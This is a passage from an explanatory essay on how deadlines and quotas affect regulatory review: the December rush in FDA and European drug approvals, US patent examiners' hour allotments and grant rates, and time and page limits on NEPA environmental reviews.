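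The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The analysis has a separate row for each disease a drug treats, which turns 3,312 American drugs into more than 9,000 observations. Rows for the same drug share an approval date and apparently a count of reports, but the uncertainty calculation groups rows by disease instead of by drug, so a drug that treats five diseases can count as nearly five separate pieces of evidence.

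A popular drug gets more reports because more people take it. The adjustment for prescriptions helps, but it sorts drugs into only ten size bands and relies on a survey that does not cover every drug. The size of the effect also depends greatly on the statistical model. When the drugs with the most reports carry the most weight, drugs approved in the US in December have twice as many reports as others. The same model finds no significant difference in the European data. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives a similar doubling from an earlier version of the study, but the 20 per cent figure is safer to rely on.

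In *Everyone's a Critic*, a post on an FDA law blog, Koblitz (2020) adds that these reports show only correlation and that the study leaves out the drugs' benefits to patients. A drug for a deadly disease may have many reports and still be worth approving. Cohen and colleagues accept the point about benefits. They write that if regulators are generally too cautious, rushing approvals in December could do more good than harm, although they see no sense in relaxing standards only at certain times of year.

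They nevertheless estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They assume 77 December approvals a year and 1,200 adverse-event reports for a typical drug. A 20 per cent increase in reports gives about 18,500 extra, of which 7.6 per cent involve a death. Other assumptions raise the total to as many as 9,000 deaths. The calculation assumes that the rush caused every death in the extra reports, which nobody has shown. The figure of 77 also seems inconsistent with the main sample, which has fewer than 45 December approvals a year even with Asia included. Under-reporting, however, would make the estimate too low, so the true number could be higher or close to zero.

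### Clearing the desk

Cohen and colleagues call their explanation "desk-clearing". Reviewers like to start a new month or year without a backlog, so they finish files before the date arrives. In a small mathematical model, a reviewer thinks that a drug has probability p of being safe. Approving it brings a reward R, but an unsafe drug costs the reviewer C, which is larger than R. The reviewer can also wait, at a cost d, and learn for certain whether the drug is safe. The best policy is then:

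- approve now if p > 1 − d / (C − R)
- refuse now if p < d / R
- otherwise wait.

With invented values of R = 1 and C = 5, and a penalty for waiting of 0.1 in an ordinary month, the reviewer immediately approves only drugs that are more than 97.5 per cent likely to be safe and immediately refuses those below 10 per cent. Before a holiday, when leaving a file open feels worse, the penalty rises to 0.4 and the thresholds move to 90 and 40 per cent. The reviewer then approves more drugs on weaker evidence, which is the result the paper stresses, but also refuses more drugs that further study would have cleared. The model therefore predicts hasty refusals in December too, but Cohen and colleagues could not look for them because they had no dates for refusals.

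The researchers suspect that the rush makes approval more likely. The FDA cites its approvals when it asks Congress for money, companies and patients protest against refusals, and harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. As Cohen told Pharmaceutical Technology, an agency cannot point to the deaths it prevented by refusing a drug. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess without data on refusals.

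A rival explanation is that reviewers leave the hardest drugs until the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or a new biological target. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a conventional drug can still be hard to assess.

Companies do not appear to time their applications to get a hurried December review. Under the FDA's user-fee deadlines, they would have to submit standard applications in February and priority ones in June, and application dates for 1,890 American drugs show no such pattern. Drugs due for a decision in December did not have significantly more reports of harm, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 20 per cent increase. Late in a review, companies could still press for a decision. In 1987, at least, some did not, since the December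 approvals of an arthritis drug and a skin ointment surprised Roche and Beecham, which both had to delay their launches until spring.

Holiday leave is a simpler explanation that the study does not rule out. If a decision on a drug is due in early January and half the team will be away, a sensible manager would finish the review before Christmas. Leave would explain the holiday surges but not the ordinary month-ends. Publicity could explain December, since FDA commissioners announce each calendar year's approval count, but it would not explain Thanksgiving. Desk-clearing fits all three patterns, although several causes may contribute.

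The best evidence that hurrying affects safety comes from comparing Decembers in different years. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, the drugs approved that month had about 10 per cent more reports of harm. Koblitz objects that several layers of staff sign off on each drug and may have settled the safety questions long before December. That is a fair criticism of the idea that a single reviewer rushes to clear a backlog. But the FDA settles the label in the final weeks before approval, and a hurried label can recommend too high a dose or omit a dangerous interaction.

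### December before the official deadlines

The FDA responded to the study by saying that the December rush is largely over. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that only about 12 per cent of new molecular entities are now approved in December, compared with almost 40 per cent of drug approvals from the 1980s until the user-fee law of 1992. The study's figure of 15 per cent is consistent with this because it goes back to 1980 and includes new versions of old drugs.

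Yearly counts support the FDA's account of both periods. The older counts come from Pink Sheet's *FDA APPROVES 15 OF 21 NEW MOLECULAR ENTITIES IN DECEMBER*, a trade report on 1987 approvals. The recent counts come from the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) and the agency's lists for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | New drugs approved | Approved in December | December share |
|---|---|---|---|
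| 1982 | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| 1983 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| 1984 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 1985 | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| 1986 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1987 | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| 2023 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| 2024 | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 2025 | 46 | 7 | 15% |

The share is 42 per cent for the six early years combined and 12 per cent for the three recent ones. Twelve per cent is still more than an even spread would give, but three years of data are too few to rule out chance.

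The change probably happened because a user-fee deadline runs from the date of each application, so every drug has its own due date. Before 1992, the end of the year was the only date that all the files shared. An official deadline may therefore spread out work that an informal target would crowd together. Abolishing the FDA's deadlines to prevent rushing in the last weeks of a review might bring back the December rush.

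The deadlines may not be the only reason approvals became more evenly spread. The fees that came with them also paid for more reviewers, and Frank Young, then the FDA's commissioner, had already promised after the rush of 1987 to spread approvals more evenly. Even without deadlines, approvals did not always crowd into December, which had a modest share of them in 1983.

Critics in the 1980s already blamed the rush for bad approvals, citing Merital, Suprol and Wellbutrin, which left the market after adverse reactions. Young replied that the reviews of Merital and Suprol were not rushed and that more time would probably not have exposed the problems. The review of Merital had taken seven years, though its last month could still have been hurried. Wellbutrin, an antidepressant, returned in 1989 with a lower maximum dose, so the problem was at least partly the amount doctors could prescribe,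 which is specified on the label.

### Spreading the work or looking twice

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies, which they describe as fairly cheap. One is to smooth approvals over the year, for example by barring a regulator from approving more than twice as many drugs in a month as it averaged over the previous 11. This limit would do little at the FDA, where an average December in their data had just under twice the approvals of other months. A stricter limit would make patients wait until January for drugs that were ready in December, and could make the FDA miss its official deadlines. It might also move the rush to November. A monthly limit also does nothing to reduce the rush at the end of each month.

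The other remedy is a "holding tank", which would keep drugs approved at a crowded time off the market until reviewers had reviewed them again, perhaps in early January. Cohen told Pharmaceutical Technology that even a quick second review "would do wonders". But if the rule covered month-ends as well as December, about half of all American approvals in the study would have needed one. Limiting it to December would reduce that to 15 per cent. Even then, patients would wait some weeks longer, and reviewers would have less time for January's new files. Some might also take less care the first time, knowing that a colleague would check.

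Regulators could exempt urgent drugs from the wait, but priority drugs are also the most likely to receive serious new warnings later. Nobody knows how much a second review would find, but an agency could measure this by giving one to a random half of its December approvals and counting how many labels changed.

Another option, raised in Pharmaceutical Technology, is to watch rushed drugs more closely once they are on sale. This doesn't delay approvals, but it finds harm only after patients have suffered it. In a later article for VoxEU, Cohen and colleagues argue for permanent spare capacity at drug regulators, mainly so that a crisis such as Covid-19 does not pull reviewers away from other drugs. Spare staff could also handle an ordinary December backlog without cutting reviews short, but the agency would have to pay them in quiet months too.

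## Examination hours and quotas at the US patent office

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) offers better evidence on hurried review than the agencies that guard against physical harm, although an undeserved patent seldom injures anyone. Researchers who study drug review, for example, have nothing comparable. The USPTO processes more than half a million applications a year and records who examined each one, what objections the examiner raised and how the case ended. A formula sets the hours each examiner gets. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so hard cases should not pile up with the examiners who have the least time.

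### Counts, grades and hours

Examiners work to a quota measured in "counts", and each application is worth two. They earn the largest share for the first action, a letter telling the applicant which claims the examiner accepts or rejects. They earn the rest later, mainly when the examiner grants the patent or the applicant abandons the application.

The office converts counts into hours according to the technology and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. The USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), a slide presentation for the public, lists allotments from about 19 to 35 hours depending on the technology. For grades other than the standard GS-12, the office divides the hours by a factor that rises with seniority, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.35 at GS-14. For an application allotted 27 hours at GS-12, a GS-7 examiner therefore gets nearly 39 hours and a GS-14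 examiner gets 20. The office then compares hours earned with hours worked. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining scores 105 per cent.

An average application gets about 19 hours, according to *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017) by the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. In that time the examiner reads the application, searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications relevant to the invention), writes up any objections and answers the applicant's replies. Examiners may spend longer on one case and make up the time on another, but the office checks their output every two weeks.

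US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who cannot state a ground for refusal must grant it. To refuse for lack of novelty, the examiner needs one earlier document that covers the whole invention. Refusing for obviousness usually takes longer, because the examiner has to find the parts of the invention in several documents and explain why a skilled person would have thought of combining them. A grant needs almost no explanation. The default when an examiner runs out of time, measured in working hours rather than calendar days, is therefore in effect a patent. Time pressure should mostly cause examiners to grant patents they should have refused. An examiner could quickly write a vague refusal instead, but the applicant would contest it and the application would come back for more work.

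The office also has a financial reason to grant patents. *Testimony of Melissa F. Wasserman* (2019), given to a Senate subcommittee, reported that an examination cost about $4,200 in 2016, while a large company paid a fee of $1,600. More than half of the patent budget came from issue and renewal fees, which the office collects only if it grants the patent. The FDA, by contrast, gets no extra fee for approving a drug. Refusing a patent application may not end the matter either, because applicants can refile as often as they like.

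### Following examiners through promotion

Most promotions cut an examiner's time per application by 10 to 15 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure how time affects decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and closed by July 2012, and obtained the grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners through freedom-of-information requests.

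Their model, in simplified form, is:

chance of a grant = examiner + year + grade + years of service + remainder

The examiner term gives each examiner a separate baseline, which accounts for career-long differences in strictness between examiners. The grade term captures how the same examiner's decisions change after a promotion. The year term removes changes that affect the whole office, such as a run of weaker applications.

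The table shows the hours allotted to applications about artificial intelligence, one of the fields given the most time, and the change in grant rates across all fields. The overall grant rate was 68 per cent.

| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, with a separate term for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
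| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with some power to sign alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The two estimates differ mostly because of the first few years of an examiner's career. Grant rates rise by about 7 percentage points between the first two years and the next two, when promotions also come quickly, so the result depends on how much of that rise the model attributes to experience and how much to promotion. Even by the lower estimate, an inventor's chance of a patent is about ten percentage points higher with a GS-14 examiner than it would have been with the same examiner at GS-7.

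The evidence on review depth points the same way, but the changes are smaller. Obviousness averaged 45 per cent of the types of objection that examiners raised, and this share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners' share of the prior art listed on the patents they granted, which averaged 55 per cent, also fell by 5 points, or by 2 points when the model includes the separate term for years of service. This second share is a crude measure of searching because it covers only granted patents and also falls if applicants submit longer lists of their own.

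Senior examiners may grant more patents because they approve bad applications, or because junior examiners, who have more time, refuse good ones. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44 per cent of these patents succeeded at both foreign offices, but those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those granted by GS-7 examiners. This suggests that some of the extra grants were mistakes, since good inventions that juniors would have wrongly refused should have done as well abroad as the rest.

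The extra patents can be much weaker than an average suggests, because they are a minority of what a senior examiner grants. The two estimates in the table imply that they make up between a seventh and a quarter of those grants. If so, the patents an examiner would have granted at either grade succeed at both foreign offices about half the time, and the extra ones succeed between almost never and a quarter of the time. This calculation is rough, since inventors who file on three continents are not typical and failure abroad does not prove that a patent is invalid. But it suggests that the extra patents were much weaker than the rest, even if some were sound.

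The researchers estimate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the grant rate would fall by 14 percentage points and the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. That calculation uses the higher estimates, and the lower ones give about half that reduction in patents.

### What else changes with promotion

Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat (2012) had earlier found, using 10,000 applications from January 2001, that examiners with longer service grant more patents. But a snapshot compares different people, and the pattern might arise because strict examiners leave sooner. Lemley and Sampat had some evidence against this explanation, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2014). Following individual examiners addresses the problem more directly, because it compares each examiner only with their own earlier record.

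Examiners gain experience as they move up the grades, but Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effects of experience and promotion because examiners spend different lengths of time in each grade. A promotion cuts an examiner's allotted hours at once, while experience builds up slowly. Grant rates jump after each promotion and eventually fall among examiners who stay in the same grade. Examiners new to GS-14 grant patents at a rate 8 points higher than when they were new to GS-12. By their ninth year at GS-14, the rate has dropped by more than 5 points. If experience made examiners lenient, the rate should keep rising. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually get better at building a case for refusal, until another promotion takes away some of the time they need for it. Higher pay does not explain the jumps either, because salaries also rise within a grade.

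The effects of promotion and experience are easiest to separate in the senior grades. Few examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so the effect of a promotion there is hard to distinguish from that of a first year's learning. The researchers call this separation "a very challenging statistical exercise" in *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), which they sent to the patent office.

Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examiners can sign some decisions alone partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14, so they may grant more because nobody is checking. Yet grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, though supervisors may informally relax. The researchers add that lazy examiners would have no reason to cut back mainly on obviousness objections, which take the most time. This argument looks weaker in the working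 paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2014), where objections for lack of novelty and for poor descriptions of the invention also fell at higher grades, though less consistently. In the published version, those objections only levelled off.

The office's budget may also explain some of the apparent effect of grade. In other work, summarised in Frakes and Wasserman's 2017 policy paper, senior examiners raised their grant rates more than juniors did when the office was short of money. The year term removes only the part of that response that all examiners share. However, the budget would not easily explain why grant rates fall again within a grade.

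Some patent lawyers reject the "bad patents" premise behind the researchers' case for more examination time. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) calls the case "seemingly innocuous" but says the premise has done great harm to the patent system. The foreign comparison answers part of this complaint because it does not rely on general impressions of patent quality. However, it does not cover the applications that examiners refused. A hurried examiner may sometimes refuse a good invention too, and nobody has measured how often.

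### Drug patents and the 2010 increase in hours

The researchers' later work on medicines is a stronger test. Drug companies usually patent an active ingredient first and then add "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or how patients take the drug. The secondary patents expire later and can keep cheaper generic versions off the market. A generic company can challenge them, but if the patent holder sues, the FDA generally has to wait up to thirty months before approving the generic.

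*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) uses the dates of individual promotions to compare patents granted shortly before and after each one. After a single promotion, US examiners granted more applications, and the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such fall for active-ingredient patents. Reduced examination time would explain this difference, because a chemical structure is relatively easy to search for, while a secondary claim, such as one about a new dosage, is harder to judge. A general slackening after promotion should have affected both types of patent. The fall was also larger when the US examiner was unlikely to have the European office's search report.

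Ten points is surprisingly large. In the 2017 study, which covered all technologies, success at the European office fell by only about 6 points across all promotions from GS-7 to GS-14. Secondary drug patents may be unusually sensitive to time, so it would be unwise to apply the drug figure to other kinds of patent.

In 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, a change unrelated to promotion. The secondary patents that examiners granted afterwards scored higher on the researchers' measures of validity. This helps answer the objection about supervision, since examiners gained time without losing a supervisor. But in the same year the office also changed how examiners earned credit and how it appraised their work, and either change could have affected quality.

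The dates when the office adds up examiners' hours may also matter. In a 2020 article on procrastination in the *Journal of Public Economics*, the same researchers reported that examiners finish nearly half of their first actions just before a deadline, and that this bunching increased when examiners began working from home. Drug regulators show a similar pattern before holidays. An examiner may work steadily and submit everything at the end, so bunching alone does not mean the work is careless.

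### Whether closer examination is worth the money

Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that the office is right not to examine applications more closely. He pointed out that very few patents ever matter commercially, and that most are never used, licensed or taken to court. If the office examined every application carefully, most of the work would go to worthless ones. Lemley thought it would be cheaper to let the courts look closely at the few patents that people fight over.

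Lemley had to guess some of the numbers. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced several of the guesses with estimates from their data and reached the opposite conclusion. Doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where academics discuss new legal scholarship. The savings would come from fewer lawsuits and less spending on applications.

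The result does not depend much on the cost of staff. The main estimate multiplies an examiner's salary by 2.04 to cover benefits, offices and management. *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) also uses a multiplier of 2.5. If the whole cost of doubling the hours rises in proportion, it comes to about $810 million, still less than the savings. The result depends more on how strongly examination time affects grants. If this effect were half as strong as the researchers assume, and the savings halved too, doubling the hours would lose money.

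Legal and administrative costs don't include much of the harm from bad patents. A company may pay for a licence or abandon a line of research because a lawsuit would be too expensive. The researchers could estimate some of these wider effects for medicines. They calculate that giving examiners 50 per cent more time for one year's secondary drug patents would bring generic competition forward by a combined 16.9 years across the affected drugs. The gain to patients and insurers would far exceed the cost of the extra hours. But companies that expect to face generics sooner may develop fewer new drugs, and the researchers do not claim to know whether the policy would still be worthwhile if they did.

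Slower examination also lengthens the queue, at least until the office can hire more examiners. Delay can keep an invention off the market and leave competitors unsure what they may build. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that an extra year's wait for patents could cost the world economy nearly $12 billion. They suspect that the office leans toward output because output is easier to measure, as the multitask model would predict, but they do not claim to have found the right balance.

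Lemley's point that few patents matter is still useful if the office can predict which ones will. Secondary drug patents are a good candidate, and extra hours for those would cost far less than doubling every examiner's time. Frakes and Wasserman also suggest moving hours from junior examiners to senior ones, which would leave the total unchanged, or phasing in over a year the cut in hours that follows a promotion. They urge the office to test such changes in controlled experiments.

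Relying on the courts makes sense only because a judge can cancel a bad patent later. Cancellation is slow and expensive, often taking years, but it returns the invention to the public. The argument for relying on later correction is much weaker for a body whose mistakes cause permanent injury.

### Stricter quotas since October 2025

The hours in the 2017 study are no longer current. The schedule had barely changed since 1976, apart from the two extra hours in 2010. The USPTO told the Senate in written answers that in October 2019 it began giving more time to the examiners with the smallest allotments, and that it planned further increases for October 2020. Drew Hirshfeld, then commissioner for patents, says in Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing* that many of the changes corrected things the office had left alone for 30 to 40 years. The smallest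 standard allotment is now about 19 hours, whereas a GS-12 examiner had 13.8 hours for a compound tool under the older schedule. Examiners may therefore be less short of time than they were when the researchers collected their data.

In October 2025 the office tightened the quota again. The table compares the old and new appraisal rules as the USPTO presented them.

| Rule | Year to September 2025 | From October 2025 |
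|---|---|---|
| Output needed for a "fully successful" rating | 95% of quota | 100% of quota |
| Output rated "unacceptable" | below 88% | below 90% |
| Weight of output in the overall rating | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of handling files on time | 30% | 10% |
| In-depth quality reviews per examiner each quarter | at least 2 | at least 4 |

An examiner with 20 hours for a case could previously take about 21 and still earn a satisfactory rating, but no longer can. This cuts the time available by about 5 per cent, perhaps a third to half as much as a typical promotion does. Going by the 2017 study's estimates, it might raise the grant rate by between half a percentage point and two percentage points, which would be hard to detect among everything else that changed. GS-15 examiners lost more time because the office also raised their seniority factor from 1.35 to 1.45.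 Together, the two changes reduce their time per case by nearly 12 per cent.

Examiners now get an hour's credit for only one applicant interview per application, or per request to continue an examination, unless a supervisor approves more. Patently-O (2025), a patent law blog that learned of the plan from examiners, predicts that this will discourage long discussions. Interviews can clear up misunderstandings, so cutting them may save an hour now but add several later. The office also trimmed the credit for applications in which a foreign office has already found patentable claims, where spending less time is easier to justify.

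Examiners had little chance to resist the plan because they had lost their union rights a month earlier, after the president declared that their work had a national security role. *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners said patent quality would slip. Examiners have complained about this for years. In focus groups run by GAO, Congress's auditor, they said that the office cares more about volume than quality and that this can make examinations less thorough.

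The new plan also gives more weight to quality, which has gained ten percentage points in an examiner's rating, while the combined share for output and timeliness has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent. Supervisors must also check every first action by senior examiners before it goes out. Senior examiners had the highest grant rates in the 2017 study and previously had the most freedom to act alone.

How well the checks work will depend on how much time supervisors have. A supervisor with eight to fifteen examiners must complete at least 32 to 60 in-depth reviews a quarter, twice as many as before, as well as the new checks on first actions. Those checks cover only the main claims and any others that the examiner proposes to allow. A supervisor in a hurry can see whether an argument makes sense, but will not easily spot an earlier patent that the examiner failed to find. GAO found that the office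 had made an earlier change to its appraisals, in fiscal year 2021, to put more weight on quality, but never evaluated whether quality improved.

The results measured so far concern speed. In the year before the new plan, the office sent out 74 per cent of its actions within the time limits that protect applicants from delay, short of its 80 per cent target, according to USPTO (2026). In April 2026 the office announced that, since October, examiners had completed more first actions than inventors had filed new applications, which had not happened within a fiscal year for nearly a decade. The office was also close to its goal of clearing almost all applications that would otherwise wait more than 36 months for a first action.

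The quota is only one possible reason for the faster work. The office has also been hiring. *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means* (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026) reports nearly 9,000 examiners and a budget for 1,500 more. The USPTO is also giving examiners AI tools, which could weaken the trade-off between speed and depth. An examiner who finds the relevant documents in minutes has more time to work out whether the invention was obvious, unless the office responds by cutting examination hours.

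Researchers could study how the quota affects quality by comparing how GS-15 and GS-14 examiners' patents fare in Europe before and after October 2025. GS-15 examiners' hours fell more than other examiners' did, without a promotion, and both groups face the same new checks on first actions. However, GS-15 examiners handle few applications, and the European decisions will take years.

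## Time and page limits on US environmental reviews

The officials who write environmental reviews in the United States describe what a road, mine or pipeline would do to its surroundings, and leave the decision to whoever issues the permit. Since 2023, Congress, the Interior Department and the Supreme Court have each made these reviews shorter or harder to challenge. Reviews have become faster, but they began speeding up before most of the new limits could have had any effect. Few people have checked whether the forecasts in long or short reviews come true.

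### A review that informs a decision

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions, including permits for private projects. If an action would have significant effects, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. If the agency is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, then either finds no significant impact or writes the full statement (Congressional Research Service, *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*). Agencies also keep lists of routine actions, called categorical exclusions, that normally need neither document.

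Completing an environmental review neither grants nor denies permission for a project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. Other laws govern the permit. An agency may approve a project that will destroy a wetland if it has studied the loss and considered alternatives.

An error in an environmental review is hard to define. If a statement correctly predicts the loss of a wetland and the agency approves the project anyway, the decision may be bad, but the review was sound. The review fails if it leaves out a serious effect, predicts it wrongly or ignores a better alternative. Even then, the failure changes the outcome only if a better review would have led officials to refuse the permit or attach different conditions. Courts mostly check whether the agency considered the right things and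 explained its decision, so a government loss in court shows a gap in the document but does not necessarily show environmental damage.

Wrongful delay is easier to recognise, because a good project that waits two extra years for a document has lost that time whatever the document contains.

### The limits since 2023

In June 2023, Congress amended NEPA to give agencies two years to complete an environmental impact statement and one year to complete an environmental assessment. A summary by PolicyRisk gives the page limits as 150 for a statement, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and 75 for an assessment. Statements previously averaged more than 600 pages excluding appendices, which the new limits also exclude.

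An agency that cannot meet its deadline may set a later one after consulting the applicant. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the project's sponsor (the company or public body that wants to build it) may also ask a court to review a missed deadline, and the court then sets a new one, usually no more than 90 days away. Missing a deadline does not approve the project, and the case stays open. A sponsor can go to court while a review is running late, but opponents who think it is moving too fast must wait until it is finished and then sue over its contents.

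In 2025, some departments adopted a default procedure for staff to publish the environmental review document when the deadline arrives, in as complete a form as they can manage.

A July 2025 budget law lets sponsors who pay 125 per cent of a review's expected cost get an assessment within 180 days or a full statement within a year. This resembles the FDA's user fees only if the money reaches the people who do the reviews. ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option* reports that the package, while still in committee, also called for repealing three earlier provisions meant to make environmental reviews more efficient and rescinding their unspent funds.

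The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the federal government's land, had set much shorter limits in April 2025. Citing a national energy emergency, it cut the time for environmental assessments to about 14 days and for full impact statements to about 28. The procedures are voluntary, and a project's sponsor must request them in writing. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists oil, gas, coal, uranium and critical minerals among the eligible projects, but wind and solar power do not qualify.

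| Route | Full statement | Assessment | Start of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 amendments | 2 years | 1 year | Earliest of three steps by the agency |
| Paid option, 2025 | 1 year | 180 days | Notice of intent for a statement, payment for an assessment |
| Interior's emergency procedures, 2025 | About 28 days | About 14 days | Notice of intent for a statement, completed application for an assessment |

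In May 2025, the Supreme Court made a thin review less risky for the agency that writes it. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. The impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but a lower court had found it inadequate because it said too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway would lead to. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study those effects. It also told judges to give "substantial deference" to agencies on which effects a review covers and how well it describes them, according to a summary of the ruling by the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*.

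In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, finalized its withdrawal of the regulations that every agency had to follow when writing environmental review documents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes its main effects on lawsuits. Opponents now have 150 days to sue, down from up to six years, and can sue only over issues they raised during the public comment period. A court that finds a review inadequate could previously cancel the approval or halt construction, but now it can only send the review back for correction while the project goes ahead.

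The new law also reduces how much there is to review. It limits full statements to effects with a reasonably close causal link to the project, and excludes speculative effects and those distant in time or place (Waters 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). It also creates new categorical exclusions, such as those for some gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and certain infrastructure repairs costing under $10 million (Johansson 2026, *BAAJA and NEPA*).

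The bill's sponsors wanted agencies to face consequences for missing deadlines, and the penalties they proposed were unusually personal. In the version Bookbinder analysed in October, senior career officials responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half their working week resolving the delay, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until they had done so. The bill would also remove the main penalty for a poor review, the chance that a court would stop the project.

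The changes to NEPA took effect when the president signed the law, but agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. It will take some years to learn how the law has affected the quality of reviews.

### The figures on review times

Comparing the headline figures from CEQ's two sets of data exaggerates the improvement. Council on Environmental Quality (2018) covered 1,161 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2017 and found a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.6. It measured from the notice of intent, the public announcement that an agency is starting a statement, to the final decision on the project. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for 2024, but it stops at the final statement, which comes before the decision. The widely quoted 4.5 years is also a mean, which a few very slow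 reviews pull upwards. A quarter of the statements in the earlier set took less than 2.2 years.

The later report does use a consistent measure for its own years, and its 2024 median is 28 per cent below that of 2020 and 20 per cent below that of 2010. Those percentages imply that the median rose from about 2.8 years in 2010 to 3.1 in 2020 before falling. For 2021 to 2024, the median was 2.4 years, eight months less than under the previous administration, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025).

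The 2023 amendments can explain only part of this. Agencies must have begun most of the statements they finished in 2024 before the law passed, although a deadline for new reviews may also have encouraged staff to clear old ones. Earlier speed targets probably contributed. A 2017 executive order set a two-year goal for large infrastructure projects, and CEQ's 2020 regulations contained time and page limits much like those Congress later adopted. More staff or a different mix of projects could have had the same effect.

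C3 News Magazine reports that 39 per cent of the statements completed since the 2023 law met the two-year limit, compared with 29 per cent before it. But the White House gives 39 per cent as the share for all of 2021 to 2024, so the figure may have little to do with the law.

Counting reviews by the year they end also leaves out slow reviews that are still unfinished. Every statement that began after June 2023 and was complete by December 2024 met the limit, because it could have taken at most 19 months. A fair test would take all the statements that agencies began in, say, the second half of 2023 and measure the share finished within two years, counting abandoned statements separately. CEQ's published series ends in 2024, before that test was possible.

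### Work that moves outside the time limit

Shorter official times can also mean that the same work is happening before the clock starts. The two-year limit runs from the earliest of three events: the agency decides that a statement is necessary, tells the applicant that an application for a right-of-way is complete, or issues its notice of intent. The agency controls all three, so it can ask the sponsor for another season of wildlife surveys before taking any of these steps, and that season won't count toward the official review time.

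Interior's emergency procedures depend much more on earlier work. Arnold & Porter's *DOI New Approach to Emergency Permitting Procedures for Energy Projects* (2025) notes that the 14 days for an assessment run from a completed application. A survey of nesting birds takes a spring, and a study of groundwater can take longer, so a 28-day review must rely on existing studies or go without them. In May 2025 Interior approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Reviewers may well have had enough time, because the site was an existing mine and the project would disturb only about three acres of new ground. They seem unlikely to have enough time for a large new mine on undeveloped land.

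In answers to common questions, the Department of the Interior (2025) says that its 28-day estimate is for projects that involve no other federal agency and need no other kind of federal review, and that other federal, state and local permits still apply. A sponsor could therefore have an environmental statement within a month and still wait much longer to start work.

Moving work to an earlier stage can be useful because a sponsor who surveys a site before choosing a route can cheaply avoid the worst places, rather than find a rare species halfway through a review and perhaps have to start again. But the public usually learns of a project from the notice of intent. If the studies and main choices come before that notice, people who live nearby will hear of the project when less of it can still be changed.

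Page limits are easier to evade than time limits and probably do less harm. An agency can turn a 600-page statement into 150 pages of text and 450 pages of appendices. The analysis is still available, and officials may be more likely to read the shorter main text. The limit would make reviews less thorough only if staff took it as a sign to do less work, or if courts stopped looking in the appendices for evidence.

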